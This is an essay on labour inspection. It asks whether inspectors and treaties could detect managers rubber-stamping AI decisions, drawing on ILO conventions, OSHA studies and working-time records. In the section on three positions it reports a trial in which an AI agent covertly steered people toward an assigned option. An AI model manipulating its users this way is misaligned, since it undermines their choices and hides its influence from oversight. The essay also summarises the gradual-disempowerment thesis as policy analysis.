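# Labour inspection and the problem of detecting AI delegation inside firms and agencies

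## Why it matters whether compliance can be seen

Labour inspectors are public officers who may enter workplaces, examine records and conditions, question people and start enforcement. If an inspector enters a mill at two in the morning, in a country that forbids night work in mills, and finds a shift at the machines, she has found the breach and can record the time and the number of workers. Another rule might require a human manager to decide every dismissal. When she checks compliance with that rule, she may find a dismissal in the personnel file that the firm's software proposed and a manager signed. The signature would look the same whether the manager spent an hour on the worker's record and came to agree with the software or signed forty such proposals before lunch without opening one.

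Many firms use software to help manage workers. *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, a labour law commentary from Wolters Kluwer, cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers worked in firms with at least one algorithmic management tool, meaning software that directs, monitors, evaluates or disciplines workers. The average for the European countries was 79%. These figures include firms whose only such tool draws up schedules, so they do not show how often software decides whether a worker is dismissed.

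AI delegation means letting an AI system in effect make a decision for which a person or body is formally responsible. The manager in the example has the recognised right to dismiss, but the words "in effect" leave open whether she has anything more than that right.

Observability is how reliably an outsider with given powers can tell whether a firm or agency keeps a rule. An inspector who may enter a mill after dark, for example, can see a night shift that would be hidden from one who may only write to the owner. An outsider can err by missing a breach or by alleging one that never happened. If 50 of 1,000 firms break a rule, a check that catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 40 guilty firms and 95 innocent ones. An inspectorate that fined every flagged firm would then fine more than twice as many innocent firms as guilty ones.

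Verification is how an outsider establishes compliance without relying only on the inspected party's word. An inspector can verify compliance by visiting the mill at night, but not by accepting a firm's annual statement that its managers make all the decisions.

### Losing influence one decision at a time

Some reasons for limiting AI delegation, such as a worker's interest in knowing who dismissed her and why, are familiar from labour law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a much broader reason in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without a sudden takeover by machines, as institutions gradually hand over work and decisions to AI.

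Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that these institutions serve people fairly well at present, and try to explain why. People exert deliberate pressure by voting, striking and boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on institutions' need for people in order to function. A state needs taxpayers, and it needs soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A firm needs workers, who can leave, and customers, who mostly live on wages. AI systems that fill these roles remove that need, and with it a pressure to serve people that nobody had to organise. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to heed citizens because they can do without their taxes. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, since each handover can make sense to the manager or minister who approves it. The losses also spread, because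 firms that profit from replacing people gain money to lobby the state that might have restrained them.

This is a forecast based on mechanisms and historical analogies, and it leaves large questions open, including how to tell AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has not paused inside the AI companies, at least. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI testing group Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figures on its own research and development. According to these, the company's model Claude "led" 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means completing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise,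 correct and approve. According to the same report, people at these companies still set the broad direction and make the most consequential decisions.

Among other remedies, Kulveit and colleagues list laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI autonomy in particular domains. Such limits, which a legislature sets and voters can revise, fit their diagnosis. If the harm comes from thousands of separate choices, each defensible, no single manager can stop it, but a law can bind all managers at once. Kulveit and colleagues nonetheless call these measures stopgaps. They warn that the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and that companies may delegate to AI regardless of the law. They also want someone to track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. Both the limits and the tracking depend on outsiders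 being able to find out when a company has delegated a decision to AI.

### Why rivals must see one another

The argument that links a limit to observability has four steps:

1. A limit on AI delegation costs the firms and states that keep it.
2. A firm or state that bears this cost alone loses ground, so it will keep the limit only if its rivals do.
3. It cannot take its rivals' word for that, since each of them gains by promising restraint and then breaking the promise. It has to see what they do, or trust someone who can.
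4. A limit whose breach nobody can see will therefore give way, even if every party would prefer that all of them kept it.

Game theorists call the underlying situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies that were discussing a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. That dispute has the same structure, although it concerned the pace of AI development rather than who makes decisions inside a firm.

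The cost in step 1 can grow over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Pistillo and colleagues explain that the gap should widen because, once software does most of a job, the steps that wait for a person set the pace. Suppose a process has ten steps, each of which takes a person a day and an AI system almost no time. Handing over the first step shortens the process by a tenth. Handing over the ninth, when two days of human work remain, halves it. Keeping people in the last few decisions therefore slows a firm proportionally more as it automates the others, and those last decisions are likely to be the ones that a legislature most wanted to protect.

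Step 3 can hold even if inspectors miss some breaches. Let *g* be what a firm gains from a breach, *p* the probability that inspectors catch it and *s* the sanction. For a firm that only counts money, the breach pays as long as *g* is greater than *p* × *s*. If the firm gains €1 million and risks a fine of €5 million, inspectors need to catch just over one breach in five to deter it. If better AI raises the gain to €4 million and the fine stays the same, they need to catch more than four in five. An inspectorate that misses many breaches can therefore deter firms for a while and then stop deterring them, even though nothing about the inspectorate has changed.

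A firm does not have to watch its domestic competitors itself if it trusts an inspectorate to do so. The problem is harder between countries, because each state must judge what happens in offices that its own officers have no right to enter.

### The labour precedent

This argument is much older than AI. In 1831, as Zandvliet recounts in *Trade, investment and labour* (2019), wool manufacturers from Scotland and the north of England protested against a proposal to cap the working day at eleven hours, forbid night work for children and set a minimum age of nine. They said it would raise prices and lose them trade to foreign manufacturers. Charles Hindley, a member of parliament who had supported the proposal, suggested instead that countries regulate labour conditions by treaty, as they did the slave trade. States later made such agreements. In 1904 France lowered tariffs on Italian goods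 and promised equal treatment to Italian migrants, and in return Italy undertook to enforce a set of labour standards at home.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, is the only United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers set standards together, and it has 187 member states, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Its Conventions are treaties that bind the states that ratify them. According to the preamble to the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*, one nation's failure to adopt humane conditions is "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve their own. People who want limits on AI look to the ILO because its standards bind competitors and concern what happens inside workplaces. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *AI at Work Is a Global Governance Stress Test*, Michael Santoro and Brewer Stone warn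 that firms can move AI-intensive work to the weakest jurisdictions, and they propose that the ILO set the global standard.

The history only partly supports the coordination argument, however. Countries passed their first national labour laws without waiting for a treaty because, as Arthur Fontaine wrote in 1920, the abuses were so grave that the public conscience would not tolerate delay. Zandvliet shows that labour laws spread across eighteen states between 1880 and 1913, while falling trade costs exposed their industries to more competition. Agreement between countries became important later, when legislators turned to lesser abuses. Kevin Banks, whom Zandvliet also cites, argues that fear of competition restrained European labour policy for much of the century. Both accounts can be right, because a count of the laws that passed leaves out those that fear prevented. If the same pattern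 holds for AI, a limit on delegating decisions that trouble the public conscience, such as prison sentences, might survive without similar limits abroad, but a limit on delegating firms' choice of suppliers probably would not.

The ILO has since adopted rules that cover the signed dismissal itself, at least for gig work. On 12 June 2026 its conference adopted Convention No. 193, which Human Rights Watch (2026) describe as the first global treaty with binding labour standards for that sector. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) obliges states to require platforms to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or generate decisions. A worker whose account is closed by an automated decision may ask for a written explanation and a review, with "appropriate human involvement". According to the law firm Littler, these clauses were among the most contested,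 partly because they arguably regulate technology rather than labour. The Convention takes effect a year after two states have ratified it, so it cannot bind any state before mid-2027, and it leaves enforcement to each state that ratifies it. Bot Populi also point out that platforms do not have to disclose what part people play in a supposedly automated process, or how an algorithm's output becomes a manager's decision.

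### From a rule to a sanction

A Convention can thus require human involvement without giving anyone the means to check it. To find where a limit fails, it helps to treat enforcement as a chain of five links: a rule, a trace that a breach leaves, access to that trace, a test that distinguishes a breach from compliance, and a sanction.

| Link | A ban on night work in a mill | A duty on managers to decide dismissals |
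|---|---|---|
| Rule | Nobody works there between set hours | A person, not software, decides |
| Trace | People at the machines, time and wage records | The software's proposal, the signature, perhaps a log of what the manager opened and for how long |
| Access | A right to enter at night | A right to obtain the firm's logs, and possibly its supplier's |
| Test | Check the clock and count the people | Tell a judgement from a rubber stamp |
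| Sanction | A fine or prosecution | A fine, or the worker's reinstatement |

Rubber-stamping means approving an AI system's proposal without forming one's own judgement, and testing for it is the obvious difficulty in the right-hand column. The wording of a rule can cause problems before any test is applied. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Wolters Kluwer notes that its application may therefore depend on whether a person took part, even where the algorithm's recommendation weighed heavily. A rule of that form gives firms a strong reason to collect signatures as evidence that a person was involved.

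Lawyers know how to address the problem of access. Santoro and Stone want employers to assess how an AI system would affect workers' rights before they use it, and they want courts to presume a dismissal unlawful if the assessment is missing. The burden of proof would then fall on the employer, which holds the records.

### Three positions

Whether the labour precedent helps depends on which links hold, and there are three broad views about that.

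One view is that the precedent of labour inspection fails because outsiders cannot see AI delegation. An inspector cannot observe whether a manager exercised judgement or simply approved what the AI proposed, because the difference lies in the manager's thinking. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to this view but are much more cautious, writing that the complexity and opacity of AI may hamper regulators and that traditional labour oversight "may not readily adapt". A trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues gives the view some support. In 86% of cases, people chose the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. The agent's influence depends on how many would have chosen that option anyway, but any record of the trial would show a human making a choice.

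Software, however, may leave more records than a factory floor did. A mill owner with a lookout at the gate could send the night shift home before an inspector reached it, whereas a computer system can store every proposal, the time of each approval and the pages the manager opened in between. Santoro and Stone similarly call the design choices behind workplace AI "auditable", though they are concerned with biased algorithms, not inattentive managers. Records help only if the firm keeps them and someone else may read them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier AI companies' disclosures of what they have delegated are voluntary and sporadic, and each company uses its own measures.

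Both camps may be holding AI to a standard that labour inspection never met. Inspectors miss a great deal, and *The ILO's Role in Global Governance*, written by Jakovleski, Jerbi and Biersteker at the organisation's centenary, notes that labour standards continue to be violated. On this third view, the standards had an effect anyway, and detecting only some AI delegation might also be enough. In principle, partial detection can still deter violations. But inspectors who see little for themselves depend on reports from others, which may be harder to get for AI delegation. A worker on an illegal night shift knows that she is on it and can complain, whereas a worker whom software picked out for dismissal may not know that software was involved, because the letter she received carries only a manager's name.

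## How labour inspection works and what it achieves

The ILO's *Labour Inspection Convention, 1947 (No. 81)* contains the main international rules on labour inspection. It came into force in 1950. A list attached to the ILO text shows 145 ratifications by May 2016, and neither the United States nor China is on it.

A state that ratifies Convention No. 81 must maintain an inspection service for industry, and for commerce too unless it opts out of that part. The inspectors enforce the law on working conditions and advise employers and workers on how to comply with it. They also tell the government about abuses that no law yet covers. If an inspector finds that a manager signs software's dismissal decisions without reading them, and no rule forbids this, she cannot act against the firm. She can still report the practice, and the legislature may first hear of it that way. Inspectors must be public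 officials with secure jobs, which gives them some protection from a new government or from an employer with influence in the ministry.

### What an inspector may do on a visit

Article 12 allows an inspector with proper credentials to enter any workplace subject to inspection, at any hour and without notice. If she has reason to believe that a building is such a workplace but isn't sure, as with a house where sewing machines are running, she may enter only by day. She must tell the employer that she is there unless she thinks this would hamper her work. Some laws require inspectors to warn the employer first or to get another agency's consent. The ILO's non-binding *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022) call such laws incompatible with the Convention and recommend that states repeal them.

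Once inside a workplace, an inspector may question the employer or the staff, alone or in front of witnesses. The right to question staff alone matters because a worker is unlikely to describe an illegal double shift while her manager listens.

She may also demand and copy registers and other documents, but only those that national law requires the employer to keep. These usually include a wage register, but would include a log of what a manager opened before signing a dismissal only if a law required the firm to keep one. Article 12 adds a general power to make "any examination, test or enquiry" she considers necessary, and a lawyer might stretch that to cover software logs. But a firm that never stored the logs would have nothing to hand over. An employer can also falsify a register, which is one more reason to question the workers.

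Finally, she may take samples of materials and substances for analysis, as long as she tells the employer. A sample of dust or solvent can prove a breach that no witness understood. Few inspectors can analyse samples themselves, so the Convention requires states to involve specialists in medicine, engineering, electricity and chemistry.

If an inspector finds a danger to health or safety, Article 13 lets her order the employer to alter the plant by a set date, or to act at once if the danger is imminent. In some legal systems she has to ask another authority to issue the order.

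### Complaints, prosecutions and annual reports

Many visits begin with a complaint. Under Article 15, inspectors must keep the source absolutely confidential and may not hint to the employer that a complaint prompted the visit. This protects workers only if inspectors also make many visits without a complaint, because otherwise every inspected employer would know that someone had complained. According to the ILO, such visits are also needed because the most vulnerable workers often do not complain. Article 15 also forbids inspectors to have any interest in the firms they supervise, or to reveal trade secrets even after they leave the service.

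Article 16 requires inspections to be as frequent and thorough as is necessary for effective enforcement, but it doesn't specify a number of visits, so a state can claim to meet the standard at almost any level of staffing.

Under Article 17, employers who break the law are liable to prompt prosecution without a warning, though national law may make exceptions. Inspectors may choose to warn or advise them instead. The ILO expects inspectors to distinguish serious or repeated breaches, which call for a penalty, from misunderstandings, which may need only a warning. Article 18 requires adequate penalties for breaches and for obstructing inspectors.

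Articles 20 and 21 require the central inspection authority to publish an annual report, within 12 months of the end of the year it covers, on its staff, the workplaces it covers, visits, violations, penalties, accidents and occupational diseases. The report includes only the violations that inspectors found. If the number falls, employers may be behaving better or inspectors may be making fewer visits, so readers also need the number of visits. A Recommendation adopted with the Convention asks states to count day and night visits separately, which would show whether inspectors visit workplaces at night.

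### Farms and government offices

Convention No. 81 covers industry and commerce. In 1969 the ILO's conference extended the system to farms with Convention No. 129, which gives inspectors nearly the same powers. The main difference is that an inspector needs the farmer's consent or a special authorisation to enter his private house, which is often on the farm. A state may extend inspection to sharecroppers, members of cooperatives and the farmer's own family. It may also let representatives of occupational organisations supplement the public inspectors.

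A Protocol of 1995, in force since 1998, extends Convention No. 81 to what it calls non-commercial services, meaning every workplace that is neither industrial nor commercial. These include government offices, so the Protocol is the instrument most directly relevant to public agencies that use AI, but it also allows the widest exceptions. A state may exclude essential national administration, the armed services, the police and the prisons if inspecting them would raise substantial special problems. It must then explain the exclusion to the ILO and, as far as it can, arrange some other form of inspection. Alternatively, it may include these workplaces but require inspectors to hold a security clearance, make an appointment or do without confidential documents. Labour inspectors may therefore be unable to make unannounced visits to a prison where an official approves whatever risk score the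 software produces.

### National inspectors and international reports

All these inspectors work for their own states. The Conventions give no ILO official a right to enter a mill, and a French inspector has no powers in Italy. The ILO recommends that inspectorates make up for this with liaison offices, agreements between states and joint inspections.

The ILO supervises the states mainly by reading the reports they send. Each inspectorate's annual report must reach the organisation within three months of publication. States also report on the laws they use to apply the Convention, and the ILO's Committee of Experts has surveyed how states apply the inspection standards six times since 1951. Some rules make it harder for a state to loosen its commitments quietly. For example, a government may exempt a thinly populated region where it considers enforcement impracticable, but only if it names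 the region in its first report.

Verification is much stronger within a country than between countries. An inspector can check an employer's claims by visiting the workplace, while the ILO relies largely on what governments report, including what they report about their own inspectors.

### When a breach pays

The earlier condition for deterrence used a single probability, the chance that inspectors catch a breach. That chance has two parts, because an inspector must first turn up and then notice what is wrong. Let *p* now be the chance of a visit in a given year, *d* the chance that a visit finds the breach, *F* the penalty and *g* what the employer gains from a year's breach. An employer who only counts money complies when

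*p* × *d* × *F* > *g*

Suppose inspectors visit 2% of workplaces a year and detect an existing breach 80% of the time when they visit. An employer in breach then has a 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6%, chance of being caught that year. If the breach is worth €5,000 to the employer, the penalty must exceed €312,500 for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. If an equally valuable breach is harder to see and inspectors detect it only 10% of the time, the penalty must exceed €2.5 million.

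That is 500 times the gain, and few legal systems would allow it. The ILO wants penalties to be proportionate to the offence. Raising a fine beyond what a small firm can pay also adds no deterrence. The inspectorate could instead leave the fine at €312,500, but it would then have to visit 16% of workplaces a year, which means eight times as many visits. If rubber-stamped decisions are as hard to detect as the pessimists believe, a limit on AI delegation would face this problem from the start.

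The formula describes an employer who knows the law and the odds and cares only about money. Real employers differ in several ways, and some fear for their reputation more than they fear the fine. In Duke Sanford School of Public Policy's *One Press Release OSHA Violations Yields Compliance Equal 210 Inspections*, a former head of the US safety regulator says company lawyers told him this about their clients. The article also reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after the regulator publicised the manufacturer's safety violations.

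Others break rules without meaning to. Johnson (2017) points out in *Regulation by Shaming* that the United States has hundreds of safety standards, and even a well-intentioned firm may fall short of some. Advice will help such a firm more than a threat. Habit also matters, since a manager who has always sent the night shift home on time may never work out how much the firm would gain by keeping them late. Managers also rarely know the true value of *p*, so they act on a guess, which a news story about a fine can quickly change.

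### How often inspectors come

The ILO advises against using the number of inspectors per worker as the only benchmark of an inspectorate's reach. An inspector in a city of large factories can reach more workers in a day than one who drives between farms, and the ratio doesn't reflect how complex the law is or whether the inspector has a car. Where an inspectorate does not refund travel costs, its staff rarely reach some workplaces.

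The share of workplaces that inspectors visit is closer to the *p* in the formula. In 2016, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts made 75,000 inspections, which according to Johnson covered less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces under OSHA's rules. At that rate, inspectors would visit the average workplace about once a century. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), Johnson, Levine and Toffel still put the share below 1%.

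With *p* at 0.01, *d* at 0.8 and a penalty of $40,000, which is large by OSHA's standards, the left side of the formula is $320. An employer who cared only about money would spend no more than that each year on obeying the rule.

The chance of inspection varies widely around this average, however, because inspectors do not choose workplaces evenly. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) breaks down the 35,820 inspections that federal OSHA made in fiscal year 2015. OSHA had planned 16,527 of them in advance. Employee complaints led to 9,037 (about a quarter of the total), referrals from other people to 4,705, and deaths or catastrophes to 912. An employer whose staff are likely to complain therefore faces a far higher chance of a visit than 1%.

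Inspection is also more likely at workplaces with bad records, but most of these are still not inspected. Between August 2010 and September 2011, OSHA inspected only 16% of the workplaces it had listed as having the highest injury rates.

### Whether inspections reduce injuries

Simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones would make inspection look harmful, because inspectors go where people get hurt. Some early American studies tried to avoid this by comparing workplaces that inspectors visited early in the year with those they visited late, on the theory that the first group had more time to improve. They found almost no effect. But Li and Singleton note that the workplaces inspectors visited first also tended to have more accidents. This could have hidden a benefit.

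Random selection avoids the problem. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used workers' compensation claims from 1996 to 2006 to compare 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited. Injuries fell by 9.4% more in the inspected group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign of harm to employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival, although critics of safety regulation say that it destroys jobs.

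The study by Levine and colleagues was not quite a randomised experiment, despite its title. They did not know which workplaces had been entered in the draw for inspection but not selected, so they built a comparison group by matching on industry, region and other traits. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the study's causal evidence as moderate in a review. The reviewers were reassured that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

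A later federal programme came closer to a true lottery. Each year from 1999 to 2014, OSHA listed roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and about 7,000 more with the next highest. If a local office could not visit its whole list, it entered the number of visits it could manage, and software picked that many workplaces at random. The same three researchers used these draws in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) and found that, over five years, an inspection prevented 2.4 injuries serious enough to keep the worker away from work, a fall of 9%.

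The analysis the researchers had committed to before seeing the results found a weaker effect. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that supported the study, reports in its summary, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, that workplaces randomly selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries, whether or not an inspector came. It estimates a 4% reduction, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, at the workplaces inspectors visited. Neither result quite reached statistical significance (p = 0.07, compared with the usual threshold of 0.05).

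Part of the gap between 4% and 9% probably arises because many workplaces that lost the draw appeared on a later list and were inspected anyway. Johnson and colleagues show that by the fourth year after a draw, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces that the software chose and 28% of those it passed over. The 4% figure does not correct for this, so it understates the effect. Still, it comes from the analysis that left the researchers the least freedom to choose among methods. Together, the two figures suggest a real but modest benefit somewhere between them.

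Even a modest benefit can justify the expense of an inspection. The researchers quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) value the injuries that one inspection prevents at about $125,000, roughly 35 times what it costs OSHA. They put the social cost of a serious injury at about $53,500, so an inspection that prevents only 0.8 serious injuries still yields a benefit of about $43,000, more than twelve times OSHA's cost of $3,400. Neither ratio includes what employers spend on making the workplace safer.

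Li and Singleton studied the same programme with a different method. OSHA put a workplace on its list if its injury rate exceeded a cutoff, so they compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below, which should be alike in most other respects. They found that an inspection cut injuries that led to absence, lighter duties or a change of job by about 20% in the following calendar year, but had no effect in later years or on other measures of injury. The improvement was clearest in manufacturing and less evident in health services. In data from 2007 alone, the effect was small and statistically insignificant, as it had been in an earlier report by the firm Summit Consulting. One year of data may be too little to detect an effect of this size.

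These federal results rely on injury figures reported by employers, some of whom might have reported fewer injuries to avoid another inspection, without preventing any. Johnson and colleagues therefore concentrated on serious injuries, which are harder to hide, and checked their results after excluding firms that OSHA had cited for bad record-keeping. The Californian study is less vulnerable to this problem because it used insurance claims.

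### The threat of a visit

The deterrence condition implies that a higher chance of inspection should improve safety even at workplaces that no inspector visits. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cutoff. Those just above were about 31 percentage points more likely to get an inspection that year or the next. But among workplaces that OSHA had not picked for a visit, those just above the cutoff had no fewer injuries the following year than those just below.

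The result shows that secretly raising the chance of a visit achieves nothing beyond the visits themselves, but it does not show what an announced increase would do. OSHA did not tell a workplace that it was on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year, so managers could hardly respond to a risk that they did not know had risen. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears against the formula, which treats a rise in *p* as equivalent to an equal proportional rise in the fine.

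OSHA's press releases provide some evidence on that. In 2009 OSHA standardised a practice that had varied between its regions and began to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. It sent the releases to local newspapers and the trade press. It did not publish the cutoff, so Johnson could compare what happened around workplaces with penalties just above and just below it.

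After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. The effect weakened with distance but was still present at up to fifty kilometres. Serious accidents also became rarer, so these workplaces had apparently become safer, not just better prepared for inspections. In the published study, Johnson (2020) calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The working paper had put the number at 40 or more. Both numbers are large, but the exact figure depends a good deal on the method.

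Fear of a fine may explain part of this, since news of a nearby firm's penalty reminds managers that inspectors exist. But Johnson found in the working paper that compliance improved only in areas where unions were strong, though there it improved even at workplaces without a union. He concludes that employers were mainly afraid of their workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. The American Economic Association adds that the decline of unions and local newspapers may weaken the effect. Publicity about AI delegation would similarly need to reach workers or customers who mind that software makes the decisions and who can punish the firm for it.

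### Choosing where to go

Inspectors who can visit only a few workplaces can also try to choose them better. OSHA's lists of workplaces to inspect were based on injuries in a single year, two years earlier. Johnson and colleagues estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented under other rules. Choosing the workplaces with the most injuries over several years would have prevented 1.9 times as many as OSHA's lists did, Conversable Economist reports. Using machine learning to predict which workplaces would have the most injuries would have raised this to 2.1 times, and using it to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries would have raised it to 2.2 times.

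The simple rule thus captures most of the gain. A single bad year may be bad luck that the employer has already put right, whereas several in a row suggest a lasting problem. The rule is also easier than a machine-learning model to explain to an employer who asks why the inspector came. Under any fixed rule, though, a firm that knows it is far down the list can relax, so Conversable Economist suggests keeping some visits random.

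All of these rules depend on data that OSHA had to collect first. Before 1999 it aimed its planned inspections at whole industries with high injury rates, and its inspectors kept visiting workplaces that were fairly safe. To improve its targeting, it began in 1996 to survey 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year about their injuries, which the law already required them to log. It audited a random sample of the answers and fined employers for false ones. An inspectorate for AI delegation would start in the position OSHA was in before the survey, because it might know which industries use the most software but not which firms delegate decisions to it.

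## What inspectors can and cannot see of hours, child labour and hazards

The ILO's list of matters for inspectors to enforce includes hours, safety and the employment of children, in the informal economy as well as the formal one. Whether inspections deter an employer from breaking these rules depends partly on *d*, the chance that a visit finds an existing breach, and *d* differs greatly from rule to rule. An inspector who walks through a sawmill will notice within minutes that a saw has no guard, but she could spend a week with the mill's payroll and never learn that the men work unpaid on Saturdays.

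### Hours

Working-time law has the advantage of using a unit everyone agrees on, the hour. The European Union's Working Time Directive limits the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime, and entitles workers to 11 hours' rest in every 24. Courts have argued over whether time on call counts as work, but once they settle that, working time can be calculated by adding up the hours.

An inspector who finds people at the machines at two in the morning knows there is a night shift, but she can't tell by looking whether the woman at the third loom has worked 40 hours this week or 60. Only records or someone's memory can show that a weekly limit was breached.

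Spanish employers had to record overtime but, on the prevailing reading of the law, not ordinary hours. Nobody can tell when overtime begins without knowing the ordinary hours worked. CCOO, a trade union federation, sued Deutsche Bank's Spanish subsidiary to make it record the hours worked each day. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States must require employers to set up a system* (2019), the union wanted to verify that the bank kept to the agreed hours. The Spanish court that heard the dispute noted that 53.7% of overtime in Spain went unrecorded.

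The EU Court sided with the union. *Do employers need to record working time*, a commentary on the case, recounts the judges' finding that without a system for recording working time, nobody can reliably establish how long or when a person worked, and workers find it excessively difficult to enforce their rights. Member states must therefore require employers to set up an "objective, reliable and accessible" system. The directive itself only limits hours and does not mention evidence, but the judges inferred a duty to create it from those limits. If a rule required a person to decide dismissals, a court could similarly infer a duty to log how that person decided them.

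Some employers keep two sets of books, a true one for paying workers and a false one for the inspector. The inspector can sometimes expose the false set by comparing it with something the employer did not think to alter. If the register lists ten machinists and each sews 20 shirts in a normal day, a delivery note for 400 shirts a day means that the register omits hours or workers.

Lorries carry a record that is harder to falsify. In the EU a driver may normally drive for nine hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half. A tachograph, a sealed device linked to a motion sensor on the gearbox, registers when the lorry moves, and each driver inserts a personal card. Newer models also store satellite positions and can transmit signs of tampering to roadside officers, who use them to choose which lorries to stop. EU law requires states to check at least 3% of drivers' working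 days.

Some drivers put a magnet on the tachograph's sensor, so that the device registers rest while the lorry is moving, or insert a colleague's card. Inspectors can check toll and fuel receipts for evidence of both tricks. The bigger gap is that the tachograph measures only driving. A driver who spends two hours unloading has to select "other work" by hand, and can select "rest" instead.

Greece has built a comparable system for ordinary workplaces. Employees register the start and end of each shift with a digital work card, and the data go directly to ERGANI II, the labour ministry's information system. ERGANI II sorts the time into normal hours and two kinds of overtime. *Ψηφιακή Κάρτα Εργασίας* (vimatisko.gr, 2026) explains that employees can check their own entries in an app. On 16 November 2026 the ministry made the card compulsory in more sectors, including consultancies, warehouses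 and gambling, which brought its coverage to about 2.5 million workers.

In the 13 sectors that already used the digital work card, recorded overtime rose by 35% in the first nine months of 2026. iefimerida.gr's *Ψηφιακή Κάρτα Εργασίας* (2026) reports a total of 7.75 million hours, and Cretalive's *Ψηφιακή Κάρτα Εργασίας* (2026) reports an increase of about 2 million. Some of the extra hours may be new work rather than overtime that employers used to hide, so the rise is at best an upper bound on the hidden overtime that the card revealed.

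Greek inspectors carried out 82,233 inspections in 2025, up from 65,286 in 2022, according to Skai.gr's *Επιθεώρηση Εργασίας* (2026). Τζαφέρης (2026) reports in *Επιθεώρηση Εργασίας* that the 2025 inspections led to 19,093 sanctions and nearly €54 million in fines, and that the most common breach was failure to use the card fully or at all, with 2,994 cases. In the first half of 2026, inspectors carried out 41,486 inspections and found 8,690 breaches. Βλάχος (2026), in *Ψηφιακή Κάρτα*, lists the most frequent kinds of breach, and the average fine for each is easy to work out from the list.

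| Breach, January to June 2026 | Cases | Total fines | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work card not used properly | 1,695 | €7.22 million | €4,260 |
| Unpaid wages and bonuses | 919 | €2.41 million | €2,630 |
| Refusing entry or information, or giving false information | 686 | €1.42 million | €2,070 |
| Neglected formalities | 634 | €0.67 million | €1,050 |
| Undeclared work | 599 | €6.73 million | €11,240 |

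The average fine for obstructing an inspector was less than a fifth of the average fine for undeclared work. The obstruction category includes trivial errors as well as locked doors, so the fine for locking an inspector out may be well above the average. But if it isn't, an employer with an undeclared cook saves money by keeping the inspector out.

These figures do not show how many Greek employers break the law. The inspectorate picks its targets from ERGANI data and from complaints by workers and unions, and a single visit can produce several sanctions.

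The card records when someone scans it, which may not match the hours the employee works. *Η «μαύρη» υπερωρία επιμένει στην εστίαση* (Monemvasiotis, 2026) describes catering shifts that are declared as four hours but last ten, and staff who keep working after they clock out. *Φέρετρα, ψυγεία, ξαπλώστρες, κρυφές βάρδιες* (Nikitas, 2026) reports that some employers hold their workers' cards themselves. All these businesses can look compliant in the database.

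A visit can still expose unrecorded hours, because the data arrive in real time. If the system shows that a cook went home at five and an inspector finds him working at nine, she has found a breach. Some employers therefore hide workers during visits. Inspectors have found staff in cold rooms and coffins, and others posing as customers, according to *Τα κόλπα των εργοδοτών για να παρακάμψουν την ψηφιακή κάρτα εργασίας* (Μπαζαίος, 2026). Other employers label ordinary staff as heads of department, probably because limits on hours do not apply to managers. To detect this, the inspector has to find out what work the person actually does.

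Many seafarers falsify the records of work and rest that international conventions require them to keep so that officials in port can check for fatigue. *Quantifying an inconvenient truth* (Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of seafarers with 6,304 usable responses. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 88.3% said they broke the limits on work and rest at least once a month, and 64.3% said they sometimes adjusted the record when they did. The researchers chose "adjusted" to avoid causing offence, but they define it as deliberate concealment.

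Unions, shipping associations and others advertised this survey for volunteers, so exhausted seafarers may have been more likely to respond. But older surveys also found under-recording. Only 37.3% of British seafarers in one, and 31% of junior Latvian officers in another, said they never under-recorded their working hours. Britain's marine accident investigators wrote in 2004 that many ships keep inaccurate rest records that "almost invariably show compliance with the regulations".

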